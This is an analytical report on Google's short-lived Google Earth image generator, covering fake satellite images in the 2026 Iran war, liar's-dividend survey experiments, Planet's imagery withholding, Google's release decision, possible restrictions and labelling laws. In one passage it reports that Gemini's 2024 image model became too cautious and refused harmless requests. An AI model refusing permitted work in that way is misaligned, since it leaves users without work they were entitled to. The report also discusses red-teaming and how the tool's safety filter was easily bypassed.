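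The European Space Agency is backing projects of that second kind. ESA's *SITH* describes a service that would sign an image at each stage, let users trace it back to its origin and rate the trustworthiness of the companies involved. In March 2025 it was still a demonstration project with a list of requirements and a first sketch of the interface. Grzybowski presents another, Trace4EO, which is meant to document what happened to the data during processing. No large commercial satellite company appears to offer images to the public with signatures anyone can check.

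If a satellite company signed its images, a screenshot would still lose the signature, just as it loses a provenance record, because its hash would not match the original's. Anyone checking the screenshot would have to find the signed original in the company's catalogue and compare the two by eye. To find it, they would need to know which company took the image and when, and a screenshot often doesn't include either.

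## What harm fake satellite images do

By the time an analyst exposes a fake satellite image, millions of people may have seen it. Critics of Google's tool feared that some viewers would believe such fakes, and that people who knew how easy they were to make would stop believing genuine images. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 had already given both fears some support, five months before Google added the button.

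### The fake strike on a radar in Qatar

Iran answered the attack by firing on American bases around the Gulf. The Tehran Times then posted "before" and "after" images on X of American radar equipment in Qatar that Iran had supposedly "completely destroyed". The AI Incident Database's *Tehran Times* page dates the incident to 28 February, the first day of the war.

The pictures actually showed the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Manama, Bahrain, in a Google Earth view about a year old. Someone had used AI to add the destruction, but the parked cars had not moved, which revealed the forgery. *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026), an article for the Australian news agency AAP, gave more evidence. The "after" picture had buildings at the top and bottom that were missing from the "before" picture, and Google's SynthID checker reported that Google AI had made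 "all or part" of it.

DW gives more than 950,000 views for the Tehran Times post, while AFP's report in the Taipei Times says the picture got millions of views as it spread in several languages. Both figures can be right, since the first covers a single post and the second includes copies. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and nobody surveyed viewers to find out how many believed it.

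Iran did hit the base in Bahrain that Saturday. *What satellite images reveal about damage to US bases in the Gulf* (Beaule, 2026) describes a Planet image from the next day that shows several large buildings and two satellite communications terminals destroyed. The New York Times found that Iran had destroyed half of a warehouse complex and two large terminals or radomes (white domes that cover antennas), according to The Maritime Executive's *Satellite Imaging Reveals Drone Strike Damage at US Navy Base in Bahrain* (2026). The white dome in the fake pair was one of the structures that Iran had really damaged. Ynet describes later images in the Wall Street Journal that showed damage to command centres and at least 12 other buildings.

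Al Udeid, the big American base in Qatar, had also been hit by two ballistic missiles, Al Jazeera reported on 1 March. A Washington Post investigation, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in May, found that Iran had hit a satellite communications site there.

A person who believed the fake was wrong about what Iran had destroyed and where, but right that Iranian weapons had got through and wrecked valuable equipment. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the Post eventually counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites. That was scores more targets than anyone had publicly acknowledged. Someone who relied on official statements could have ended up with a less accurate idea of the war than someone who believed the fake.

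The Bahrain case is therefore weaker evidence of harm than its fame suggests. It is good evidence that a fake satellite image can reach a huge audience within days, but the false belief that the image spread was fairly close to the truth. A fake image of a bombed hospital where no bomb had fallen would be much worse.

### More than a hundred AI fakes in two weeks

The Bahrain picture was one of many fakes. The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war from its first two weeks, in an article by Stuart Thompson and Alexander Cardia whose opening is reproduced in Art of the Prank's *You Say You Want a Revolution*. They reached a combined audience of millions on platforms such as X, TikTok and Facebook, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. The true number of fakes was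 almost certainly higher, since the Times could count only those it found.

Satellite images seem to have been a small part of this, since most examples in the coverage are ground-level scenes, such as explosions in Tel Aviv or a burning American aircraft carrier. But viewers are less likely to catch a fake satellite image, because few know what a real one should look like. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification, told DW that if someone changes a small detail, "most likely nobody will notice". Brady Africk, an analyst of satellite imagery at the American Enterprise Institute, said that many people wrongly assume the pictures are hard to fake because they are complicated to take.

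Professional editors can be fooled too, especially by pictures from a supplier they trust. The German news magazine Der Spiegel took down several pictures of Iran that AI had very probably made. The Decoder reports that they came from an agency called SalamPix and entered German image databases through a French agency. Die Zeit, the Süddeutsche Zeitung and other outlets were also affected. These were press photos, not satellite images, but the case lends some support to van Ess's argument that a fake can seem credible because of its source. The editors probably wouldn't have accepted the same pictures from an unknown account on X.

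People can profit from spreading fakes even if they don't care about the war. Brookings, a Washington research institute, notes that X pays users based on how many impressions their posts get, so a false picture can earn money even if a fact-checker exposes it the next day.

View counts don't show what people did after seeing a fake. The best-known fake with a measurable effect is a photograph of smoke near the Pentagon, which was shared thousands of times in May 2023. Futures on the Dow Jones share index fell briefly, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), and officials quickly confirmed that nothing had happened.

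That was a ground-level picture of a building just outside Washington, which plenty of people could check in person. Oil traders would have had more trouble checking NPR's test picture of Kharg Island on fire, because few outsiders can see the island and a useful satellite image might take days to arrive. Africk told AFP that false satellite images could affect financial markets, but the report in the Taipei Times gives no example of one that had.

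### How a liar can profit from other people's fakes

People with something to hide can benefit from fakes without making any. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a person caught by genuine evidence can call it fake and hope that others will believe the claim or at least doubt the evidence. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend in 2018.

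*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) describes how defendants in war crimes trials could dismiss real evidence as fake. A commander who faces a recording of an unlawful order may say that someone cloned the voice. The claim can help the defence even if the judges reject it, presumably because the prosecution has to spend time showing that the recording is genuine. A government whose army had burned a village could likewise claim that a satellite image of the damage was fake.

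Three political scientists, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, tested whether the tactic works. They ran five survey experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, with 15,287 American adults in total. Each participant learned about a real politician who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The experiments used four politicians, two from each main party, and none was in office or running for it.

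In four of the experiments, some participants saw no reply from the politician. Others saw a reply, written by the researchers, that dismissed the story as fake. One version of the reply played on people's general uncertainty about what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. The researchers then asked participants whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

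In two of these experiments, some participants read a transcript of the remarks and others watched the video. The table shows how much the false reply raised support compared with no reply. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers varied. By the usual standards of political psychology, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.2 is a medium one.

| Story and reply | February 2021 (2,503 people) | November 2022 (4,432 people) |
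|---|---|---|
| Text, reply plays on uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Text, reply blames opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Video, reply plays on uncertainty | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Video, reply blames opponents | No reliable effect | +0.14 |

Among people who read the story in 2021, 44% opposed the politician if they saw no reply, compared with 32% to 34% if they saw a reply that called the story fake. The tactic usually failed against video. The researchers suspected that people find video harder to dismiss, but the wording may also have mattered, because the politician only had to deny a text report but had to allege that someone had built a deepfake when the story was a video.

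Two other results make the dividend look smaller. In an experiment with 2,996 people, a claim of fakery won more support than an apology but not reliably more than a plain denial, which politicians could use long before deepfakes. In another experiment, with 2,518 people, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated the gain in support. That gain was already small, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

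The evidence on whether a false reply changes what people believe is mixed. In the last experiment, the researchers asked directly whether the politician had made the remark. About 35% of people who saw a false reply said yes, compared with 44% of those who saw no reply. Earlier experiments asked vaguer questions and found no clear effect.

The experiments did not include satellite images or any evidence of war crimes, and they ended before most people had used an image generator. Satellite images may have been hard to deny, more like video than text, because people thought they were hard to fake. If the image generator in Google Earth changes that belief, a government may find a satellite image as easy to deny as a written report. This is the strongest reason to take the critics' fear seriously, but it is an untested inference.

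### Genuine pictures that people called AI

People have already dismissed genuine pictures from recent wars as fake. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported around 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed it was authentic. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), published the day Google launched its tool, describes the case.

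In March 2026, an X account claimed that a picture of a huge crowd in Tehran published by the New York Times was AI-generated. A photojournalist had taken it, according to *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026). People also labelled authentic photos from Iran as fake during the shorter war of June 2025. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, describes a picture from Tehran of a corpse in rubble, which some people claimed came from Syria.

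A video from Rafah in May 2025 showed Palestinians cheering as they queued for food at a site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a group with American and Israeli backing. Many people online called it AI-generated, but Hany Farid, an expert in digital forensics, found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the doubters were right to distrust the foundation and that the video was propaganda, even though the footage was real.

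The term "liar's dividend" fits some of these cases badly, because the people who doubted the Rafah video and the graves may have been sincere. Someone who has seen a hundred fakes in two weeks can honestly mistake a real picture for a fake. Whether or not the doubters were sincere, the families in Minab had to prove that their children's graves were real.

Fakes of real events can make this worse. In April 2026, the pro-Israel commentator Eyal Yakoby posted a picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as evidence of the Iranian government's killing of protesters in January. The killings had happened, but fact-checkers showed that the picture was AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this gave the government a fake it could use to discredit all the genuine evidence. They don't cite an official who did so. The same reasoning applies to the Bahrain picture, which anyone could have used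 to cast doubt on the real damage there.

All of these disputed pictures show scenes at ground level. Clear examples of people dismissing genuine satellite images as AI are harder to find, and satellite images helped settle what had happened in Minab. The Pentagon at first disputed that the United States had probably hit the school, but CJR recounts how several news organisations used commercial satellite images to show that it probably had. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content* describes journalists using satellite images to verify atrocities in el-Fasher while many AI-generated and mislabelled pictures were circulating. In both cases, reporters treated satellite images as strong evidence even though they knew that fakes were common.

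### When companies withhold the real images

Satellite images can settle a dispute only if people can get them. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people are still arguing about what happened. Planet, which photographs most of the Earth's land about once a day, began withholding its images of the region in the war's first week.

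| Date in 2026 | What Planet did |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days |
| 11 March | Extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Withheld images from 9 March onwards indefinitely, with case-by-case exceptions |
| Early July | Reopened access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March |

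Even the four-day delay was longer than Strick's 72 hours. Planet said in March it wanted to stop adversaries from using its pictures to attack allied forces and civilians. In April it said the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the conflict. Its competitor Vantor said it had received no such request but was applying its own limits, according to *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026). The July figure comes from *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026), a Russian-language report from Israel.

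The security argument is reasonable for a short delay but weaker for an indefinite one. Sam Lair, who researches weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem and guessed that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. CJR also said that there is no evidence that Iranian forces used pictures from any American satellite company, and that Iran has its own sources. But outsiders would have trouble knowing what Iran's military had looked at. On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that commercial companies were again limiting images of the Middle East because US officials and members of Congress worried that Iran was using them for targeting.

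DW and The Decoder argue that fakes take the place of real satellite images when those disappear. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether satellite fakes became more common or more successful after 6 March. The most famous fake had already spread by then, and it reached a huge audience even though news organisations had published genuine images of the damage in Bahrain by 2 March.

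The effect on reporters is clearer. Several told CJR about stories they would have done with Planet's images, including some about damage to American equipment. The Washington Post found a way around the problem when Iran released satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on American and allied sites. The Tehran Times picture was a good reason to be suspicious of these images, so the Post's reporters laid them over older Planet pictures and blurrier European ones, and concluded that they appeared to be genuine. The reporters reached the count of 217 structures using the Iranian images and their own search of older Planet images. Readers who dismissed every Iranian satellite image because of the Bahrain fake would have missed true ones.

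The Federation of American Scientists fears that public maps will be quietly altered, which is harder to notice than a missing image. Governments have tried this with cruder methods. According to the federation, Israel replaced several military sites on its official map with fake farms, deserts or splotches of paint. AI would make the fake farms more convincing. But there is no evidence that any mapping company has used AI this way, and Google's tool could not have done so because using it did not change the globe that others saw.

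### How much Google's tool added

Jake Godin of Bellingcat told NPR that fakes would proliferate because one-click generation made them easier to produce. Deepfake Watch likewise says that the Bahrain picture took several manual steps to make, and that Google then reduced those steps to one prompt.

The tool saved a determined forger very little work. People could already give the Gemini app a screenshot of Google Earth, and anyone who used the new button still had to take a screenshot to export the picture. The Bahrain fake contained a SynthID watermark, so whoever made it had probably used a Google model already. Propagandists evidently had no trouble making pictures, given how many fakes appeared in the war's first two weeks.

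The button probably made more difference to people who would never have thought of faking a satellite image. A tool inside a popular map gives them the idea, and anlen and Gregory argue that it also makes faking images seem normal. Most of these users would probably make jokes or pictures of their dream house. But strangers can repost the jokes without their captions, and fact-checkers have to spend time on a fake even if few people believe it. Alimardani and Rigot report that journalists and fact-checkers already found the volume of AI content about the Iran war overwhelming.

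The Federation of American Scientists fears that fake satellite images will cause panic, confusion and sudden swings in public opinion. It says that experts are not mainly worried about fakes starting wars or influencing targeting. Another reply to the critics, that armies don't rely on Google Earth, therefore doesn't address the more careful critics' concerns, although major powers can check a picture of a new missile base against a fresh image from a military satellite.

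A fake satellite image of a burning district or a blocked road could mislead civilians in a war zone, who can't request a real one to check it. People in Tehran faced a similar problem in June 2025, though it didn't involve satellite images. Israel sent them evacuation warnings, often vague or in the middle of the night, while AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages also circulated. Alimardani and Rigot describe residents trying to work out which warnings were real.

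The tool probably did little direct harm, mainly because it was available for little more than a day. Its daily limit also kept ordinary users to a couple of images. As of early December 2026, no picture from the tool is known to have deceived a wide audience. The pictures that spread furthest were the testers' demonstrations. GeoConfirmed came closest to reporting misuse in its post, but it did not say that anyone had been fooled.

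A small local hoax made with the tool could easily have gone unnoticed. A cropped screenshot from Google Earth looks much like one from the Gemini app, and a SynthID result shows the public only that Google's AI was involved. Google may be able to identify the tool's pictures from its own records, but it has not published how many there are or where they spread. Fact-checkers would probably have found a hoax on the scale of the Bahrain fake, since they exposed that picture within days and have had four months to find another.

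### Predictions about trust

The broadest claims about the tool concern trust in satellite imagery as a whole. Ross Burley of the Centre for Information Resilience, which had asked Google to reverse its decision, told AFP that this trust "could be irrevocably damaged overnight", The Straits Times reports. OSINTtechnical said in the post that Axios quotes that catastrophic damage had already happened. Godin predicted that governments would now be more likely to call real satellite images fake.

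None of them cited a measurement, and none seems to exist. OSINTtechnical could not have known within hours whether public opinion about satellite images had changed. Most people had probably never heard of the tool when Google withdrew it. Burley's "irrevocably" is also hard to defend, since trust in satellite images had survived earlier scandals, including the Russian ministry's MH17 pictures.

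Related studies leave the effect on trust uncertain. In the political scientists' experiments, falsely calling a report fake once did not reduce people's trust in the media compared with not replying. Trust was lower than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. The experiments did not test the effect of hearing such claims for years, which is closer to what critics fear. Participants in the 2024 user study rejected a quarter of the genuine aerial images, two years before Google's image generator could have influenced them.

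Researchers could test the prediction by telling some participants about tools like Google's, then showing all of them genuine satellite images of an atrocity and a government's claim that AI made the images. If those who were told about the tools believed the government more often than the others did, the critics would have evidence that such tools damage trust. It is probably too late to measure the effect of the July launch itself, because nobody appears to have surveyed public trust in satellite images just before it.

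## Google's release decision and what a safer version would need

Outside researchers missed the chance to measure public trust before the launch. Google had a better opportunity for early testing, because it could have tried to misuse its own tool before anyone else had access. Little is known about whether it did.

### What is known about testing

On launch day Evan Hill, who investigates visual evidence for the Washington Post, wrote on X of being "very curious how or if this idea was red teamed internally", NPR reported. Red-teaming means having people attack a product before release to find out how it can go wrong. Google does not appear to have answered publicly. Its launch post does not mention testing or misuse, and its withdrawal statement does not explain how the tool was approved.

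Google does red-team its image models in general. A Google DeepMind page about the Pro image model, a sibling of Nano Banana 2, describes red-teaming and evaluations on content safety, "including child safety, and representation". Neither topic has much to do with a false bomb crater, so a model could pass tests like these and still be unsuitable for use in a map.

Google had evidently considered that people might confuse generated views with real ones, because its help page gives that as the reason for the visible watermark. It is unclear whether anyone at Google typed "bomb crater" into the finished tool. The tool would probably have drawn one, since van Ess got all four of the scenes requested on the first day. So Google either didn't run that test or saw the result and launched anyway.

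It seems more likely that Google didn't know the filter failed than that it knew and released the tool anyway. Google told van Ess on launch day that it prevented images on harmful topics, which would be a strange thing to announce after watching the filter fail. But this is weak evidence, because the people who write public statements may not know what the testers found. The Federation of American Scientists sees "a degree of negligence" in the tool's development, which could be true whether or not Google knew.

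ZURB, a design firm, reports that the technology site ZDNet had early access to the tool and found that it put the wrong buildings around Independence Hall in a historical scene and garbled the text in infographics. If that second-hand account is right, Google let technology reporters try the tool before launch, but there is no sign that it asked anyone who investigates war crimes to do the same.

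### Google's reasons for withdrawing it

In the statement that Schenck reproduced, Google blamed people who shared screenshots that appeared to violate its policies. It also promised "stronger guardrails", which can only change what the tool makes or who may use it, not what people post on X. By promising them, Google partly conceded that the tool itself had been too permissive.

Google's general AI policy mostly forbids deception, so it is a poor fit for the testers' screenshots, which the testers said were fake. A rule in Google's brand guidelines is a better fit for some other screenshots. It tells people not to "significantly alter" Google Earth imagery without clear context that the result is a simulation, a projection or fiction. The rule doesn't mention intent, so someone who posted a cropped picture of an invented missile site with no caption would break it even if they meant it as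 a joke. Van Ess's labelled examples would comply. Google has not said whether it had this rule in mind.

Google also said that geospatial professionals had used the feature for useful purposes. It gave no examples, and the feature was available for little more than a day, long enough for a professional to try it but hardly long enough to finish a project. The brand guidelines limit professional use further, if they apply to generated images. They permit Google Earth pictures in business proposals and presentations, but forbid commercial use on the web, including in real estate listings. Under those rules, an architect could show a client an image of the Tokyo shopping district that Horowitz suggested, but couldn't use it to promote the firm on its website.

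### WITNESS's argument for assessment before launch

In the fullest criticism of the release decision, from the human rights group WITNESS, anlen and Gregory argue that Google should have assessed the risks and consulted outside experts before launch. Their argument depends on several claims, some much stronger than others.

They first argue that Google should not govern Google Earth like an ordinary consumer app, because journalists, human rights investigators and courts use it as evidence. This is hard to dispute, and Google came close to saying so when it withdrew the tool.

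They then argue that the misuse was foreseeable. WITNESS had warned in a 2024 report about synthetic evidence of military operations and damaged infrastructure tied to real places. News coverage of the Bahrain fake gave Google a more specific warning five months before the launch.

anlen and Gregory also argue that companies should judge a product by its foreseeable misuse as well as its intended use. Most people would accept some form of this principle, but on its own it would also count against Photoshop, which people foreseeably misuse too. anlen and Gregory answer that a button inside a trusted map makes forgery easier and makes it seem normal.

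The main disagreement is over how much the button affected casual users and public trust. The case against it depends mostly on these two effects, because it saved a skilled forger very little work, and nobody has measured either one. Someone who thinks both effects are small can accept the rest of the argument and still consider the launch a minor mistake.

WITNESS also says watermarks and content restrictions are no substitute for good product design, and the tests of Google's filter and watermark support this.

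Consulting outsiders would probably have exposed the problem, since outsiders found it within hours. anlen and Gregory write as though Google consulted nobody, but they offer no direct evidence of that. Google didn't need experts to think of testing for a fake bomb crater. Experts would have been more useful for fakes that look harmless, such as an intact hospital, which a general safety team might never think to test.

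They conclude that companies should not only assess such tools but also demonstrate that they "can be deployed safely" before releasing them worldwide. They don't say what would count as a demonstration. If it means that nobody could make a convincing fake, no photorealistic editor could pass. A more modest standard would require a company to publish which misuses it tested, how often the tool refused them, and who outside the company tried it. Google could have met that standard and answered Hill by linking to the results.

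#### The case for launching and withdrawing quickly

Google's defenders could reply that Google's process worked. Planners, teachers and architects had real uses for the tool. Google labelled it experimental, listened to complaints and withdrew it the next day, apparently before any picture from it had fooled a wide audience. Companies can't predict every use of a general tool, so quick withdrawal is also a safeguard, and it doesn't delay every harmless feature for months.

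This reply has a lot of merit, but it is a better defence of experiments than of a worldwide launch, because Google could have learned the same lesson from a few hundred invited users. If the only choices were a brief mistake and a long review of every map feature, the brief mistake might well be better. But withdrawing the tool can't recall screenshots, and Google withdrew it quickly only because people who wanted it gone made the most prominent fakes and announced them, whereas a propagandist would have kept quiet.

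The legitimate uses also depended less on this tool than Google implied. Users have been able to import their own 3D models into Google Earth since April 2026, according to Google's release notes. This lets an architect place a building with the correct dimensions on its actual plot, which the image generator couldn't guarantee. Importing takes more skill and requires a finished model, so it doesn't help a homeowner with a vague idea for a cabin. Teachers would lose a vivid picture of Pompeii, though they might not want to rely on it if ZDNet's experience was typical.

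### How Google handled two similar tools

The Next Web compares the withdrawal to Google's 2024 pause on generating pictures of people in Gemini. A tool from April 2026 that puts generated scenes into Street View is in some ways a closer comparison.

| Tool | First users | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of people in Gemini, February 2024 | Users of the Gemini app | Paused after three weeks; returned to paying users first |
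| Generated scenes in Street View, April 2026 | Businesses that applied, for US places only | Opened to some subscribers in May; added to another Google product in August |
| Image generator in Google Earth, July 2026 | Everyone on the web version, worldwide | Withdrawn the next day |

#### The 2024 pause

*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gave two causes for the Gemini failure. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense, such as some historical scenes. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan, then a senior vice president, promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned. Google has published no comparable explanation of what went wrong in Google Earth.

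Gemini's pause on generating images of people lasted about six months. Google announced the feature's return on 28 August 2024, starting with paying subscribers in English (SiliconANGLE, 2024). In *New in Gemini*, Google credited red-teaming and better evaluation sets, among other work. Li reported in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* that the feature had reached some free accounts, apparently in February 2025, a year after the pause began. At the same pace, paying users would get the Google Earth tool back in early February 2027, so its absence in December 2026 is weak evidence that Google has abandoned it.

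The 2024 problem was easier to fix, though, because those pictures were inaccurate and a more accurate model would improve them. The same change would add to the harm from the Google Earth pictures, which were dangerous because they looked right. In 2024 Google could also switch off pictures of people and leave the rest of the generator running. In 2026 it withdrew the whole generator, including the infographics, perhaps because it had no reliable way to separate the harmful pictures from the others.

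When Google brought back AI-generated pictures of people, it did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable individuals. An equivalent rule for places would forbid photorealistic images of identifiable places, which the Google Earth tool was built to produce.

#### The Street View tool

Google's *Three new ways to build with real-world imagery and AI* (2026) introduced Maps Imagery Grounding for film studios, advertisers and other businesses. A studio could ask for a spaceship over the Washington Square Arch in New York, get a picture based on Street View, and then animate it. Companies had to apply for access, and they used the tool on Google's AI platform for businesses rather than on the public map.

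Google soon loosened the restrictions. On 19 May, Rivas, Herbert and Segaran (2026) announced in *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* that adult subscribers to a $200 plan could use the same technology to explore invented worlds that start from real US streets. In August, Google (2026) told developers that the technology was also available in Flow, its tool for making images and videos. Google was therefore still expanding access to this technology the month after it withdrew the Google Earth image generator, which also put invented scenes in real places.

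Google's published safeguards for Street View are mainly about privacy. Google says it filters whole bodies and vehicles out of the photographs before its models use them, and leaves out any image that someone has newly asked it to blur. These steps protect passers-by but don't stop anyone from adding a false explosion. Applying the vehicle filter to aerial views could even help forgers, because parked cars that match those in an older image are one of the best clues that a fake was made from it.

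The staged release is still a useful precedent, because it limited how many people could cause trouble while Google learned. Google also stages more ordinary features. For seven months it offered the assistant that answers questions about the map only in the United States, then added six more countries, probably more because of language and data than safety. Google released the image generator worldwide on its first day, and PhoneArena found it available on a free plan.

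### Five ways to restrict the tool

A safer version could limit who uses the tool, where it works or what its pictures look like. Of the five restrictions below, only the visible label comes from a critic quoted in the coverage. The other four are inferences from the objections to the tool and from how Google restricts its other products. Nobody has tested them on this tool.

#### Access for verified professionals

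Google could require users to prove that they work for, say, a planning department or an architecture firm. It already verifies some noncommercial professionals, to whom it began offering credits for its paid Google Earth plans three days before the launch.

This would stop most pranksters and make the others hesitate, since Google could trace a picture to a named account. It also fits the likely harm quite well, because casual users gained the most new ability from the button. But casual users would also be the ones to lose the tool, including homeowners and, if Google defined "professional" narrowly, teachers.

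Verification would do less against organised deception, because a state-linked newspaper is a real news organisation and a government's mapping agency is a real professional user. Google would have to decide which of them to trust, and some would use a different image model instead.

#### Blocked regions

Google could switch the tool off in countries at war. This would have stopped at most three of the seven scenes AFP generated, those in Iran, Russia and Syria.

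Blocking the tool in places like Kharkiv and Gaza would stop people with some of the best reasons to use it, such as a planner who wants to show residents a rebuilt street. It would still be available for less pressing uses elsewhere, such as adding glass domes to an office park in California.

The list would also go out of date just when it mattered. The Bahrain fake appeared on the first day of the war with Iran, and Bahrain probably would not have been on anyone's list the day before. The fake's caption also placed it in Qatar. A forger can use a permitted place and lie about where it is, although investigators can expose the lie by geolocating the image.

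Blocking small areas around military bases would be worse, because a blocked patch of desert would reveal a secret site just as a blur does. Google would have to block whole countries or large regions instead.

#### A plainly artificial drawing style

A safer version could return a watercolour, a line drawing or a plain white model of the new building. Nobody would mistake a watercolour of a burning oil terminal for a satellite image. The style covers the whole picture, unlike a label in the corner, so it survives cropping and screenshots.

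Google already has the technology to make images that aren't photorealistic. When it brought Imagen 3 to Gemini in 2024, it advertised oil paintings and claymation scenes. Architects have long shown clients sketches, and a drawing of Pompeii is arguably less misleading than a photorealistic image, since much of the scene is conjecture. But a version limited to such styles would be less useful to someone who needs to judge how a building's materials look in a particular light, and Google would lose the photorealism that it advertised.

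A forger could ask another image model to turn the drawing into a photograph. But starting with a screenshot of the real map would be easier, so the Google Earth tool would no longer offer much advantage. This option is therefore the best of the five for the public version, provided the model keeps the style when users ask it to "refine" the picture.

#### A label across the picture

Emily Black, the NYU computer scientist, told Hong that an invisible watermark won't alert ordinary viewers, who need a visible one over the image. If Google repeated a label across the whole picture, the label would warn people who never use a checker, and nobody could remove it by cropping a corner. It would also spoil the view, which matters to an architect trying to impress a client.

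The label could fail even if it stayed in place. In Black's ongoing research on text chatbots, wrong advice made people significantly more likely to say they would do something harmful, even with a disclaimer that chatbots can make mistakes. This may not apply to pictures, because a label such as "this building does not exist" is more specific than that disclaimer. Under Google's own guidelines, an altered image should come with context that it is a simulation or fiction. That wording would be better than "AI-generated" alone, which could leave a viewer thinking that software had only sharpened a real photograph.

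A forger could also remove the label with an image editor. As with the drawing style, the extra work would mostly deter less determined forgers.

#### A separate product

Google could move the generator out of Google Earth and give it another name. This would address the complaint that the same product is used both to record places and to invent them, and professionals would need only a few extra clicks. Google did roughly this with the Street View tool, which it offers in several AI products but not as a button on the public map.

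Separating the image generator from Google Earth would do very little to protect people who see its pictures on X, though it would do more for Google Earth's reputation. A photorealistic view based on Google Earth looks the same whichever program made it, and anyone with a screenshot can already make one in the separate Gemini app.

Google could combine some of these by giving everyone drawings and reserving photorealistic pictures, with a label across them, for verified users. That would keep most of the uses described in the launch post and make it harder to create a fake in Google Earth than in the Gemini app.

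### What labelling laws require

Hong wrote that the European Union's AI Act required companies such as Google to make synthetic content detectable, and that Google complied by embedding SynthID. Article 50 of the Act does contain that duty, but it was not due to apply until 2 August 2026, two days after the withdrawal. California's AI Transparency Act had the same start date, after a 2025 amendment delayed it from 1 January. Google did not mention either law when it withdrew the tool, and there is no evidence that either influenced the decision.

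Older models may get more time to meet Europe's marking duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to comply. Lawmakers could change that date, but Google's model might qualify for any extra time because it had been available since February 2026. A delay would not affect the two days in July, when the duty did not yet apply.

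If the tool had stayed up, both laws would probably have covered it once their duties applied. The table gives their main requirements.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marking | The provider must make output detectable as AI-generated, in a form that software can read | The provider must embed its name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier |
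| Visible label | Professional users must disclose deepfakes | The provider must offer users the option |
| Public checker | No separate duty in the article | The provider must offer a free one |

Article 50 exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. Adding a nuclear plant to an image of a desert would not qualify. The Act also requires marks to be robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. Google could cite SynthID's test results as evidence of robustness, but its case for interoperability was weaker in July, when people needed separate checkers for pictures from Google and OpenAI.

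The Act's definition of a deepfake fits these pictures well because it includes AI images that resemble existing places or events and would falsely appear authentic. But people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes do not have to disclose deepfakes. An architecture firm that published a convincing picture of a new shopping district might have to label it, while a private person who posted a fake crater as a hoax would not.

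California's law applies to generators with more than a million monthly users, a threshold Google would almost certainly meet. The date and time in the hidden marking the law requires could help investigators, because a picture presented as showing a strike in March is plainly false if its marking gives a July creation date. Google had already gone further than the law requires by putting a visible label on every picture.

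Neither set of labelling rules requires a company to test a map feature for misuse or to refuse to generate a bomb crater. The rules also do little about a screenshot that has lost its marks. From January 2027, the California amendment will require large online platforms to look for provenance data in what users post and show it to viewers. But this requirement covers data in formats from established standards bodies, a description that fits C2PA records better than SynthID, and taking a screenshot removes C2PA records.
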